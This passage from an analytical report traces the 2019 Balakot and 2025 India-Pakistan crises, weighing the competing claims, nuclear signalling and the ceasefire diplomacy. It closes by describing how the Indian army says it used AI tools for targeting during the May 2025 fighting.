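The images make a miss much more likely than a hit, but they don't account for all the bombs. India said it dropped five, villagers pointed to four craters and the satellite analysts found three. Pakistan also made independent checking harder. It twice cancelled visits by journalists and took eight of them to the site only after more than a month, with some areas still covered in tarpaulin, according to Newslaundry's *Balakot and the problem of Battle Damage Assessment* (2019).

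Uncertainty about the damage was useful during the crisis because it let Modi tell Indian voters that he had punished the militants, while Pakistan could tell its public that India had only damaged some trees. Three hundred deaths would have been much harder for Pakistan to play down. But India disliked having its claims doubted, and when it attacked in May 2025, it showed reporters video and satellite images the same morning (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

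### Pakistan's reply

Pakistan struck back in daylight on 27 February, when its aircraft fired across the Line of Control from Pakistani airspace. The foreign ministry said in a statement, reproduced in ThePrint's *Pakistan says air space violation a warning shot*, that the aircraft had aimed at a "non military target" to show that Pakistan could defend itself, and had avoided loss of life. It said that Pakistan did not want to escalate but would if forced to, and rejected what it called India's attempt to establish a "new normal" of attacks on any pretext.

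India told Pakistan's envoy that the aircraft had targeted Indian military posts, according to the Indian High Commission in Colombo's *Pakistan demarched on the act of aggression against India* (2019). A later government statement said the aircraft had tried to hit military facilities and failed. India and Pakistan agree that the bombs missed India's military sites but disagree over whether Pakistan meant them to miss. Each government had called its own strike non-military to show that it was limited, and neither accepted the other's description.

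Indian fighters met the Pakistani aircraft, and Pakistan shot down a MiG-21. Its pilot, Wing Commander Abhinandan Varthaman, ejected over Pakistani-administered Kashmir and was soon captured. Pakistan said it had shot down two Indian aircraft, according to Dawn's *2 Indian aircraft violating Pakistani airspace shot down; pilot captured* (2019). India admitted losing one and said that Varthaman had first destroyed a Pakistani F-16. The Indian Embassy in Cairo's *Statement by the Spokesperson on India Pakistan Situation* (2019) cites eyewitnesses, electronic evidence and fragments of a missile that, in Pakistan's air force, only the F-16 can carry. The fragments are evidence that F-16s took part, but not that India shot one down.

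DFRLab's *IN DEPTH* (2019) tested both claims against photographs and videos of the wreckage. Every identifiable piece seemed to come from a single MiG-21. DFRLab also identified the remains of four missiles, the normal load for that aircraft, including both of the short-range type that Indian media said Varthaman had fired. If all four were still on his jet when it crashed, he had not shot anything down with them. That conclusion depends partly on one photograph posted in mid-March, which DFRLab could not prove was genuine.

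### The helicopter at Budgam

At about 10.05 that morning, while the fighter jets were fighting some 100 kilometres away, Indian forces at the Srinagar air base shot down an Indian Mi-17 helicopter that had taken off less than ten minutes earlier. It crashed at Budgam, killing the six air force personnel on board and a civilian on the ground.

An Indian Air Force inquiry found that a Spyder, an Israeli-made air defence missile, hit the helicopter that crashed in Budgam on 27 February. According to ThePrint's *IAF probe confirms 27 February Budgam chopper crash was caused by friendly fire*, the missile's operators thought an unmanned aircraft was approaching. Air traffic controllers at the same base were in contact with the helicopter and knew it was returning. The regional command network, which tracks aircraft coming from Pakistan, had not marked the helicopter as hostile.

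The helicopter's identification transponder, which identifies it to friendly radars by a coded signal, was switched off. Air force headquarters had made its use compulsory the year before, after a near-collision between two Indian aircraft. But The Tribune's *5 IAF men guilty in Budgam copter crash* reported that the Srinagar base had issued orders contradicting the rule. Staff there worried that the signal would interfere with civilian aircraft and reveal the helicopter's position to an enemy. Air traffic control had also called the helicopter back to a base that was expecting an attack, when it should have sent it somewhere safer.

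The inquiry blamed five people. In 2023 a court martial convicted the base's chief operations officer, Group Captain Suman Roy Chowdhury, on five of nine charges, including ordering the shot. ThePrint's *Military Court orders dismissal of IAF officer for shooting down own chopper* reported that the court martial recommended his dismissal, but a high court had stayed the sentence. The senior air traffic control officer received a severe reprimand on one charge and was acquitted on four. The press got many details of the inquiry from unnamed officials, but the head of the air force publicly confirmed in October 2019 that an Indian missile had hit the helicopter, The Wire reported.

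A person decided to fire on the Indian helicopter after the base mistook it for an enemy drone. The base already had information that should have prevented this, but it did not reach the launcher in time. The error did not widen the crisis, because the victims were Indian and Pakistan had nothing to retaliate for. But a base that makes this kind of mistake could also report an attack that is not happening, and its government would then have to decide how to respond.

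### How close did they come to firing missiles?

Within hours of the air battle, videos of Varthaman, bloodied and blindfolded, spread across social media, causing fury in India. That evening Doval spoke over a secure line to Asim Munir, who then headed Pakistan's main intelligence agency and now commands its armed forces. He told Munir that India was prepared to escalate and that the pilot's capture would not make it back off. This account comes from a Reuters investigation, published in the South China Morning Post as *Kashmir conflict*, that drew on five sources in Delhi, Islamabad and Washington.

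A Pakistani minister and a Western diplomat separately told Reuters that India had threatened to fire six missiles at targets in Pakistan. They did not say who had delivered the threat. The minister said Pakistan had replied, "if you will fire one missile, we will fire three". An Indian official said India was not aware of any such threat.

Other accounts give different numbers. According to Bisaria's memoir, as reported in The News International's *Imran tried to talk to Modi after Balakot airstrikes*, Pakistan's army warned its foreign secretary that nine Indian missiles were pointing at Pakistan and could be launched at any time that day. Khan tried to telephone Modi around midnight. Lewis notes in *Night of Murder* that some versions have 12 missiles, and asks whether Modi was bluffing. Modi has insisted he was not. In a speech included in *India Pakistan Night of Murder*, he told an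 election rally that April that India would have unleashed a "night of murder" if Pakistan had kept the pilot.

Indian and Pakistani sources therefore agree, despite the official denial, that Pakistan's leaders believed India might fire missiles that night. How far India had gone in preparing to do so is still unclear. Reuters found no suggestion that either side meant to use nuclear warheads, but if the missiles could carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, the side under attack could not have been sure which kind was coming.

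The US national security adviser, John Bolton, spoke to Doval during the night from Hanoi, where President Donald Trump was meeting North Korea's leader. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called both governments, and the Pakistani minister said that China and the United Arab Emirates had helped too. On the afternoon of 28 February Khan told parliament that Pakistan would free the pilot, and Varthaman went home the next day. Modi presented the release as a result of his threat. Pakistan may also have been looking for a way to stop already, having shown that it could hit back. It had said essentially this in its statement on the morning of 27 February.

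In his memoir, *Never Give an Inch* (2023), Pompeo wrote that an Indian official woke him in Hanoi to say that Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack and that India was preparing to escalate in turn. Reports disagree about who called. NDTV identifies her as Sushma Swaraj, then India's foreign minister, but the extract in Gulf Today's *Pompeo says US averted nuclear war between India Pakistan* (2023) refers to a senior Indian official as "he". Pompeo thought the world did not realise how close the two countries had come to nuclear war, but said he did not know exactly either.

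Bolton, who was handling the crisis from the same city, was much less alarmed. He wrote in his own memoir, which ThePrint quotes, that the crisis passed "perhaps because, in substance, there never really had been one". Bisaria thought Pompeo had exaggerated both the nuclear danger and the American role, according to the BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* (2025). Yusuf and Zeb found no public evidence that Pakistan had begun preparing nuclear weapons in this or any other crisis they studied.

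All of these witnesses have a stake in their accounts. Pompeo's account credits him with preventing a nuclear war. India has long rejected outside mediation, so a former Indian envoy has reason to play down the American role. Yusuf, who was soon to join Pakistan's government, was also far more worried during the crisis than his study with Zeb suggests. Speaking for the United States Institute of Peace at the time, he called it the closest the world had come to a real nuclear crisis since Cuba in 1962. His study with Zeb instead calls such episodes crises in a nuclear environment.

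Pompeo's memoir is reasonable evidence that an Indian official told him about nuclear preparations, but weak evidence that Pakistan was making any. He was repeating one side's account, and India had good reason to sound frightened if it wanted Washington to press Pakistan. The official may still have been sincere, since Pakistani media had quoted a Pakistani official warning India to consider what Pakistan's nuclear command authority "means and what it constitutes". The more likely danger that night was a conventional missile exchange, with each government guessing what the other would do next.

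### What the two governments learned

India's government said in March 2019 that the Balakot strike had achieved its objective and shown its resolve. Many Indian strategists concluded more broadly that India could bomb Pakistan proper without provoking a nuclear response. Joshi (2024), in *Five Years of Balakot*, argues that the strike called Pakistan's nuclear red lines into question and ended the self-deterrence India had practised since the 1998 tests. But one raid that probably missed its target is weak evidence of where those red lines are, because four craters in a forest gave Pakistan no reason to consider using nuclear weapons.

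Pakistan's government believed that it had answered India promptly but with restraint. It had struck within about 30 hours, captured a pilot and returned him on its own terms, and told India to expect three missiles for every one India fired. In its view, this had stopped India from making air strikes routine. Both governments therefore thought that they could use conventional force below the nuclear threshold, and that they had gained by doing so. According to an essay published by CIRSD, a research centre in Belgrade, each country seemed determined to learn the wrong lesson, which made nuclear use in the next crisis more likely.

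Christopher Clary's *Reflections on Pulwama-Balakot at Five Years* (2024), published by the Stimson Center, notes that India's leaders kept citing Uri and Balakot as proof that India no longer tolerated attacks. Such statements are meant to deter militants by making retaliation look certain. They also create what the political scientist Scott Sagan calls a commitment trap, because a leader who has promised to retaliate suffers politically at home for holding back. Clary expected any attack deadlier than Uri to put an Indian government under strong pressure to strike, even if doing nothing were wiser.

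## What happened in the four days of fighting in May 2025?

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in a meadow popular with tourists near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Survivors said the attackers had singled out Hindu men. The attack killed more people than the one at Uri in 2016, and this time the victims were civilians, so Modi's government was under pressure to retaliate, which its own statements had created. India struck Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries fought until a ceasefire on 10 May.

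Both governments made claims during the May 2025 conflict that outsiders could not check. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (Clary, 2025) compares those claims with the debris, videos and satellite images available about two weeks after the fighting. *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor* (Ladwig, 2026) adds later evidence, much of it from a Swiss study of the air war by the military historian Adrien Fontanellaz. All three studies rely on public sources, so they are more reliable on what exploded and where than on what either government intended.

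### From Pahalgam to the first strikes

The Resistance Front, an offshoot of Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed the Pahalgam attack and then withdrew the claim. Indian investigators said that three of the five attackers were Pakistani, and later identified them as Lashkar-e-Taiba operatives, citing evidence from two local men arrested for helping them. Pakistan denied any involvement, called the attack a "false flag" operation and offered to take part in a neutral investigation, which India refused. Former Indian officials told McClafferty that they did not trust such offers because of their experience after the 2008 Mumbai attack. India published little evidence connecting Pakistan to the Resistance Front, but Clary observes that most foreign governments accepted its conclusion because Pakistan had supported militant groups for so long.

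On 23 April India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, the 1960 agreement that divides the rivers of the Indus basin between the two countries. The treaty had survived every earlier crisis. Pakistan closed its airspace to Indian aircraft, stopped trade and warned that it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war. Two weeks before India's first strike, the dispute therefore already touched on economic strangulation, one of Kidwai's conditions for nuclear use.

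General Anil Chauhan, then India's chief of defence staff, described the military planning in a lecture in August 2026. According to Outlook India's *Operation Sindoor* (2026), Modi told the commanders on 29 April that they could choose the timing, but that the operation must not fail and they must secure evidence of the strikes. The demand for evidence is understandable given the long argument over Balakot.

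The commanders had first planned to use only drones, loitering munitions and guided artillery shells. According to The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff’s porous account of Operation Sindoor*, a critical commentary on the lecture, Modi wanted something "big", and his defence minister, Rajnath Singh, insisted on adding the headquarters of Jaish-e-Mohammed at Bahawalpur as a target. Bahawalpur was out of range of those weapons, so India had to send its air force.

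### Nine sites and several lost aircraft

India attacked nine sites soon after 1 am on 7 May, five in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and four in the Pakistani province of Punjab. The Indian army struck the seven nearest the Line of Control with guided artillery and drones. The air force struck the two deeper targets, Bahawalpur and the Lashkar-e-Taiba centre at Muridke. The Swiss study also describes this division between the army and the air force, according to The Week's *‘Indian pilots deliberately exposed themselves to PAF jets during Op Sindoor’* (2026). India had not attacked so far inside Punjab since 1971. Indian media reported that the aircraft used European SCALP cruise missiles and guided glide bombs, and debris in Pakistan suggests that India also fired the BrahMos, a cruise missile developed with Russia.

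India and Pakistan agree on where the missiles landed but disagree about who died. Pakistan said the strikes killed 40 civilians, including 15 children. India said it had killed more than 100 terrorists and acknowledged no civilian deaths. Clary doubts that many militants were present, because Pakistan had expected an attack for two weeks and had been emptying buildings that India might target. He thinks India chose Muridke and Bahawalpur mainly to show that militant groups were no longer safe in Pakistan's heartland.

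India called the strikes "focused, measured and non-escalatory" and said it had avoided Pakistani military sites. It said it had also told Pakistan this over the hotline between the two armies' Directors General of Military Operations (DGMOs). Pakistan considered missiles landing in Punjab an escalation, whatever India's intentions were.

Within hours Pakistan said it had shot down six Indian aircraft. According to The Wire, the six in Pakistan's list were three French-made Rafales, two Russian-designed fighters and a large drone. Several of these losses have good evidence behind them:

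- The Washington Post found visual evidence of three crash sites in India, and identified a Rafale and a Mirage 2000, neither of which Pakistan flies.
- Reuters reported three crashes in Indian-administered Kashmir, citing local officials.
- French and American officials told reporters that Pakistan had shot down at least one or two aircraft.

Clary concludes that Pakistan brought down up to four aircraft, and Ladwig concludes that India lost at least two. The Swiss study says India lost several, including at least one Rafale. No public evidence supports all six losses. At the time, India neither confirmed nor denied any losses and said only that all its pilots were home. Chauhan did not mention them in his lecture more than a year later.

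How Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft is less certain. Debris found in India shows that Pakistan fired the PL-15, a long-range Chinese air-to-air missile, and an American official told Reuters that Chinese-made J-10 fighters were involved. Some analysts think a radar aircraft guided the missiles for most of their flight, so the fighters could keep their radars off and the Indian pilots had little warning. A retired Indian general suspects Chinese-made missiles fired from the ground. Friendly fire is also possible, and India had shot down its own helicopter by mistake at Budgam in 2019.

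India's restraint probably contributed to its aircraft losses. An air force normally begins by attacking the enemy's radars and missile batteries, but India skipped this step on 7 May because these were military targets. India's naval attaché in Indonesia later said publicly that political leaders had forbidden strikes on military targets. Chauhan said the air force was free to attack anything that got in its way. Ladwig found no direct evidence of a political order, but thinks the choice of targets fits one. If so, a limit meant to keep the conflict small contributed to the losses, which gave India's air force a reason to attack Pakistani air defences next.

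The fighting could have ended there, since India had punished the militant groups and Pakistan had shot down Indian aircraft in response. But Pakistan's leaders apparently decided that these losses were not enough to deter the next Indian attack.

### A drone campaign that Pakistan denied

India said that on the night of 7–8 May, Pakistan sent drones and missiles against 15 places in northern and western India. Pakistani military spokesmen denied this and kept denying such attacks until the last night of the conflict.

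Videos, witnesses and debris clearly show that Indian gunners and missile crews were firing at something on the nights of 7–8 and 8–9 May. The evidence of what they were firing at is weaker. Clary found no pictures of drone wreckage in India from the mornings of 8 or 9 May, though Indian officials named one type, the Turkish-made Songar. He still accepts that Pakistan probably launched the attacks. Indian press reports described most of the drones as cheap and basic, and Pakistan may have used them to make India switch on its radars and reveal their positions.

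Estimates of the number of drones differ. Layton (2025), writing for the Australian air force's research centre, puts one wave at 300 to 400 drones aimed at 26 places, and reports India's count of about 600 engaged during the whole conflict. The Swiss study, which Ladwig cites, estimates more than 300 on the first night and about 600 on the second, a combined figure well above India's count. Satellite images support India's claim that the drones did little damage.

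India responded on the morning of 8 May by sending Israeli-made Harpy and Harop loitering munitions, which home in on radar signals, against Pakistani air defences. It also appears to have flown target drones as decoys. Videos and wreckage from several parts of Pakistan provide ample evidence of the attack. India said it had knocked out a radar in Lahore. Pakistan reported attacks or interceptions at 11 sites and acknowledged four wounded soldiers and "partial damage" to equipment, which partly supports India's claim. There is much less evidence for the following night, when India said it had destroyed another radar and Pakistan said it had shot down 48 drones.

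India described its attack of 8 May as a reply "in the same domain, with the same intensity". But Pakistan's government had denied carrying out the attack that India said it was answering, so its people saw an unprovoked second attack. Pakistan's chief military spokesman said that India had "lost the plot", and some members of the Pakistani elite complained privately that their government should have hit back the night before. The denial had spared Pakistan the blame for escalating, but it also increased the pressure on Pakistan to escalate further. Even Pakistanis who believed India's version had reason to dispute that the exchange was equal, because Pakistan had aimed at fairly small Indian cities, while India's drones reached Karachi and Lahore, the two largest cities in Pakistan.

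Much of the killing happened along the Line of Control, where the armies had kept a ceasefire since 2021. The ceasefire collapsed on 7 May, and they fired artillery, mortars and sometimes tank guns at each other for the rest of the conflict. More than 50 people died there, possibly most of the fewer than 200 killed in the conflict. Neither army tried to take and hold territory, and ground forces did not fight along the border south of Kashmir.

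### The night of 9–10 May

India then attacked at least 11 Pakistani military sites, mostly air bases. Air Marshal A.K. Bharti, who directed India's air operations, said the next day that India had decided to strike "where it would hurt" after Pakistan's "relentless" drone attacks. India published satellite images of nine of the sites. Independent evidence varies by site.

| Pakistani site | Evidence from outside the two governments |
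|---|---|
| Nur Khan air base, near Islamabad | Satellite images show damage; people in Islamabad heard the blasts |
| Rahim Yar Khan and Sargodha air bases | Images show cratered runways, with repairs visible at Sargodha by 11 May |
| Sukkur, Jacobabad and Bholari air bases | Images show damaged hangars but no clear sign of destroyed aircraft |
| Murid air base | Images show damage, including a strike on the entrance to an underground complex |
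| Rafiqui air base | No visible damage; Pakistan says it defended the base |
| Chunian and Pasrur radar sites | Clary found no commercial images of damage; Ladwig cites images suggesting some |
| Arifwala radar site | None found |

Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist in satellite imagery, judged that the bases had suffered some damage but remained usable. Indian social media users claimed much greater damage, including the destruction of a Pakistani radar aircraft at Bholari. Clary considers this last claim plausible but traces it mainly to an interview with a Pakistani officer who had retired 20 years earlier.

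Pakistan launched its own operation, Bunyanum Marsoos, that night, with larger drones and Fatah-I and Fatah-II ballistic missiles. After the ceasefire, its military confirmed using both missiles, and Pakistani media showed videos of launches. India displayed debris from a Fatah-I and from large Turkish-made attack drones. Indian media reported that air defences had intercepted a Fatah-II near Sirsa, about 130 kilometres inside India. This is believable because Pakistan's shorter-range missiles could not have reached that far.

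There is far less evidence that these weapons hit anything important. Pakistan said it had attacked 15 air bases and caused "major damages". India admitted limited damage at four bases, and satellite images available in the following weeks showed at most one ambiguous case of damage, at Udhampur. A drone with a small warhead can damage a radar without leaving a mark visible from space. But the Fatah missiles carry warheads comparable to those of India's cruise missiles, so most of them probably missed or never arrived. Pakistan also said it had destroyed part of an S-400, India's most advanced Russian-made air defence system, but offered almost no evidence.

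Nobody has established who escalated first that night. The interception near Sirsa apparently happened soon after midnight, Indian time. At about 2.15 am, Pakistan's chief military spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles that fell in its own state of Punjab. No evidence supports this claim. Clary suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for its own missile attack, or may have misread signs that an Indian attack was coming. Indian officials said that Pakistani missile attacks on their bases began after 1.40 am. McClafferty gives the same time for the start of India's strikes, while Clary puts India's strike on Nur Khan at about 3 am. The two attacks were so close together that each government could believe it was the one retaliating.

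In May 2025, India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan for the first time, and Pakistan fired its first conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India. It was also the first time either country had used drones to cause serious damage on the other's territory. Crewed aircraft did less than in 2019. Clary found no evidence that any entered the other country's airspace. Both air forces had reason to stay back, since each was wary of the other's air defences and could fire from a distance.

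### Why was Washington alarmed?

On 8 May the US vice president, JD Vance, said he hoped the fighting would not become a nuclear conflict, but called it "fundamentally none of our business". CNN reported that the administration received "alarming intelligence" on the morning of 9 May, Washington time. At around 9.30 pm in India that day, Vance telephoned Modi to warn of "a high probability for dramatic escalation" over the weekend. The strikes on Nur Khan and the other bases came several hours later.

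This timing rules out some popular explanations of what first alarmed Washington. The New York Times reported a fear that Pakistan would see the Nur Khan strike as a threat to its nuclear command. That fear may well have deepened American concern, but it cannot have caused Vance's call. Others link the alarm to Kirana Hills, a site associated with Pakistan's nuclear programme. Chauhan said in 2026 that a stray Indian loitering munition may have fallen there. In IANS's *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident* (2026), the retired Indian general Dhruv Katoch says that the United States became active only after that hit, but he offers no evidence of what American officials knew about it or when.

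Two other explanations fit the timing better. American intelligence agencies may have detected Pakistan preparing its Fatah missiles, though Clary is not sure this would have been enough, since the Americans had recently watched many conventional missile attacks in Ukraine and the Middle East. They may instead have detected changes in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces, which had prompted American involvement in earlier crises, but there is no public evidence of such changes. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the intelligence concerned an Indian BrahMos launch. India had apparently already fired BrahMos missiles on 7 May, however, so the report does not explain why another launch was so worrying.

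The most open nuclear signal came the next morning, 10 May. At about 8 am Indian time, Reuters reported, citing Pakistan's military, that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that decides on nuclear use. The US State Department then announced that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had spoken to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir. By 11 am, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, had said that no meeting was scheduled.

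Pakistan may have put off the meeting because a ceasefire was now possible. It may equally have announced the meeting to get Rubio's attention, just as the CIA analyst had suggested in 1999 that it might seek attention with its nuclear weapons. Knowing whether the call or the announcement came first would help to decide between these explanations, but the order is not public. Apart from this episode, both governments said less about nuclear weapons than they had in many earlier crises.

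### The strike on Nur Khan

Nur Khan air base is in the large Chaklala military area, as is the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear forces. The two are more than a kilometre apart. India clearly intended its choice of target as a message. When Bharti listed the targets, he paused to add, "Mind you: Chaklala is Islamabad."

McClafferty asked former officers and officials what message India had sent by hitting a target near a nuclear site. One retired Indian officer said the strike showed Pakistan that India could reach anything in the country. Another was confident that it would not lead to nuclear war, because such a war would hurt both countries equally. Former Indian officers insisted that India had not been aiming at nuclear facilities.

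To Pakistan, the same strike could look like a rehearsal for "decapitation", an attack that destroys a country's nuclear command so that it cannot order retaliation. Indian media later reported that India had intercepted communications in which Pakistanis worried about further attacks on their command system, but this report comes only from the Indian side and is hard to verify. Clary points out that a strike landing within a few kilometres of a nuclear headquarters is very different from an attempt to hit it, and says there is too little evidence to know how Pakistan understood the strike.

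According to Ladwig, later satellite images show that India also struck the entrance to an underground complex near the Sargodha base. The complex reputedly holds some of Pakistan's nuclear warheads. Ladwig found no evidence that India was aiming at the warheads, but a Pakistani officer watching that night would have known only that Indian missiles were landing near the nuclear headquarters and perhaps near a warhead store.

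### What the two sides thought they were doing

McClafferty's 30 interviews for BASIC, a British think tank, are the best available evidence of how specialists in both countries understood the conflict, though not of what the decision-makers thought. She concludes that most of the escalation was deliberate. India chose to strike Punjab and later the air bases, and Pakistan chose to answer with drones and missiles, each knowing that it was escalating. She saw serious risks of inadvertent and accidental escalation, made worse by deepfakes and other false reports, but thinks that neither occurred.

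That last judgement is open to question, because India's attack on 8 May looks like inadvertent escalation. India presented it as an equal reply, but many Pakistanis saw it as a new escalation, and it added to demand for a stronger response. Pakistan's leaders knew about their own drones, so they may have understood the attack better than their public did. Clary thinks each side probably saw some of the other's responses as escalation rather than as proportionate replies, though he also thinks both calibrated their actions carefully.

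McClafferty also reports a "critical divergence" between Indian and Pakistani interviewees over how weak the incentives for using nuclear weapons first were, which complicates her broader conclusion that both sides saw little reason to do so. She does not say how many interviewees held each view. Part of the split seems to come from different ideas of what nuclear weapons are for. The Indian view is that they leave room for conventional strikes. Most Pakistani experts reject this, because full-spectrum deterrence is meant to deter such strikes too. The difference matters for strikes like the one on Nur Khan air base. Someone who assumes that a conventional strike cannot lead to nuclear use will find it a safe way to send a message, while someone who fears losing the ability to retaliate may see a reason to act early.

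McClafferty still thinks the conflict fits the stability-instability model, but she sees signs of a shift towards brinkmanship, with leaders losing some control over events.

### Who ended the fighting?

India says that Pakistan asked for a ceasefire and that the two militaries agreed it directly. Pakistan credits American diplomacy and thanked Washington publicly. The known events of 10 May, in Indian time, contain support for both accounts:

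- **By about 8.30 am:** Rubio spoke to Munir and offered American help in starting talks. He seems to have obtained Pakistan's agreement to seek a ceasefire in this call or in one soon afterwards with its foreign minister.
- **9.15 am:** Pakistan's Director General of Military Operations tried to reach his Indian counterpart on the hotline. India says he was in meetings.
- **Around 11.30 am:** The State Department announced that Rubio had spoken to India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar. According to an Indian journalist close to the government, Rubio passed on Pakistan's willingness to stop, and Jaishankar replied that the offer must come over the military line.
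- **1.15 pm and 3.30 pm:** The two military operations chiefs spoke, and in the second call agreed to cease fire from 5 pm.
- **5.25 pm:** President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire as the result of American mediation. India confirmed it about half an hour later without mentioning the United States.

Rubio added that the two countries would hold talks on a broad range of issues at a neutral site, but India quickly denied agreeing to this. India also denied Trump's later statement that he had used trade to persuade the two countries to stop fighting.

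In Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026), Chauhan says India wanted to achieve its military objectives before it considered a ceasefire, and had planned more waves of strikes. One principle of the operation was that India should deliver the last blow, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Once the Pakistanis picked up the phone…’* (2026). Sargodha therefore remained an approved target even after Pakistan had made contact, as The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026) reports.

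Ladwig places a second wave of Indian strikes, on Sargodha, Jacobabad and Bholari, at around 10 am. If he is right, India hit three more bases after Pakistan first tried to call, and Pakistan could easily have taken those strikes as a rejection of its request. A rule that one side must always strike last is also dangerous because the fighting can end only if the other side does not have the same rule.

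Military historians disagree about what persuaded Pakistan to stop. The Swiss study concludes that India had won clear air superiority and so compelled Pakistan to seek a ceasefire, according to NDTV. *Airpower Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026) judges the four days in Pakistan's favour, praising its measured response and effective Chinese-made defences. Chauhan himself said Pakistan sought the ceasefire because it believed its own strikes had succeeded, which fits poorly with the idea that it was beaten. Clary had already suspected something similar, since Pakistan agreed to stop before it could have properly assessed the damage in India.

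The fighting most likely stopped for a combination of reasons. India's strikes had exposed how vulnerable Pakistan's bases were, Pakistan thought it had hit back hard enough, and Rubio gave both governments a way to stop without either having to approach the other first. If Pakistan's leaders had known immediately how little their missiles had achieved, they might have found it harder to stop.

### India's "new normal"

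On 12 May Modi said India would answer any terrorist attack on its own terms, would "not tolerate nuclear blackmail", and would no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them. He called this the "new normal". In *The political resolve was to do something big*, a June 2026 interview with Chauhan, Deshpande describes it as a decision to treat terrorist attacks as acts of war.

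Pakistan rejected the idea four days after Modi's speech. Its foreign ministry said that Pakistan's counterstrikes had restored deterrence and disproved India's conventional superiority, and that "the only acceptable norm is respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity".

The four days of fighting support part of each claim. India struck major Pakistani bases without provoking a nuclear response, which is much better evidence that a conventional war can stay below the nuclear threshold than the Balakot strike, which left four craters. But India stopped within hours of its heaviest attack, kept its ground forces out of Pakistan and accepted American help, so nobody knows whether it could go further without provoking a nuclear response. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft and kept fighting until both sides stopped, but its missiles left little visible damage, and its deterrent did not prevent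 India from attacking.

Disclosures up to late August 2026 suggest that India was willing to go further than it did. Chauhan revealed that it had approved a strike on Skardu, in the mountains of Pakistan-administered Kashmir, but cancelled it because of bad weather. The Caravan criticised his account for ignoring the lost jets and playing down both outside mediation and the real-time intelligence that China gave Pakistan. Since the conflict, Pakistan has created its Army Rocket Force and given Munir command over all its armed forces. One of McClafferty's interviewees expected the next confrontation to begin where this one ended.

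## How do the Indian and Pakistani militaries already use AI?

On 6 October 2025, Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the Indian army's information systems during the May 2025 conflict, told reporters that AI had helped the army find and strike Pakistani targets. According to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation*, he said the army had combined 23 software applications and could locate Pakistani equipment with 94 percent accuracy. Pakistan has given no comparable account. Its air force attributes its success on 7 May to a fast network of radars, aircraft and missiles.

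Accounts from both countries mix AI with ordinary networking. A network carries data, so a missile crew can see on its screen an aircraft detected by a distant radar. For decades, air forces have also used software that merges readings from several radars by fixed rules, such as treating two readings as one aircraft if their position and speed nearly match. In this report, AI means software that learns patterns from past data and uses them to recognise, predict or rank things. Data fusion, the merging of sensor readings, can use either fixed rules or a learned model. Engineers can usually trace an error in a fixed rule, but a learned model may give a confident wrong answer when its input is unlike its training data.

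| System | Function | Public evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|
| ECAS (Indian army) | Identifies radars and radios by their signals and ranks threats | The army describes a model trained on 26 years of records |
| Sanjay (Indian army) | Merges reports from battlefield sensors | The official description calls it automated and does not mention AI |
| Trinetra (Indian army) | Shows commanders a shared picture of the battlefield | The army lists it among its AI tools without explaining what the AI does |
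| IACCS (Indian air force) | Combines military and civilian radar into one air picture | Official accounts describe a network |
| Akashteer (Indian army) | Tracks low-flying threats and directs guns and missiles | The official account calls it automated; a trade magazine calls it AI |
| CENTAIC projects (Pakistan air force) | Recognise objects in satellite images, transcribe speech | AI research and prototypes, with no public record of wartime use |
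| Data Link 17 (Pakistan air force) | Passes radar data between aircraft and other equipment | None |

### India's battlefield picture

Of India's military programs, the Electronic Intelligence Collation and Analysis System (ECAS) has the strongest case for being called AI. The army uses it to sort intercepted radar and radio signals and to identify and rank threats. News Arena's *Domestic AI platforms used during Operation Sindoor* (2025) reports that programmers modified the electronic intelligence application "in record time" during the conflict, which helped locate Pakistani sensors. Working that quickly may have left little time to test the changes.

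Sanjay collects reports from sensors on the ground and in the air. India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, launched it in January 2025. According to the official description, it checks these reports, removes duplicates and fuses the rest into one surveillance picture (Singh, 2025). The army and the company Bharat Electronics developed it for about 24 billion rupees. They planned to install it in all operational brigades, divisions and corps between March and October 2025, so installation was probably incomplete when the fighting began in May. Sanjay is connected to Trinetra, which gives commanders at different levels a common view of operations and intelligence.

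Sahni also described several smaller tools. According to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), the army used small language models to collate and analyse data, and AI helped review battlefield events from the previous three hours. Other software produced heat maps that helped the joint control centre decide where to send resources. A weather program called Anuman 2.0, built with India's meteorological department, forecast conditions up to 200 kilometres away so that artillery crews could correct their aim at long range. Reports of the briefing differ on whether the program could forecast 48 or 72 hours ahead.

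Sahni credited AI with some results that came from good communications. ANI's *AI effectiveness showcased during Op Sindoor, force integrating core functions with AI* (2025) reports that he praised "AI-enabled" drones for sending live pictures without delay. AI may well have helped to analyse the pictures, but their prompt arrival depended on the radio link.

### From a radar signal to a mark on the screen

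The army has not published a technical description of how these programs fit together, but Sahni's statements and the general practice of electronic intelligence allow a rough reconstruction. Suppose a Pakistani air-defence radar near the border switches on for one minute.

1. Indian antennas pick up the radar's pulses. Receivers record their frequency, their timing and the direction they came from. If antennas in two places hear the same pulses, the two directions cross at the radar's approximate position.
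2. ECAS compares the signal with stored records of Pakistani equipment. These include each sensor's frequency and signature, where it has moved in the past and which unit it belongs to. The software can then suggest what kind of radar it is and whose.
3. The model uses earlier movements to estimate where that radar, and the weapons that normally travel with it, would be now.
4. Sanjay compares the estimate with reports from drones, ground radars and other sensors. If three sensors have detected the same radar, it should appear only once.
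5. A mark appears on the commander's screen through Trinetra, and the software ranks it against other threats.
6. The commander decides whether to attack. If artillery fires, the weather program supplies the wind data, and sensors later check the damage.

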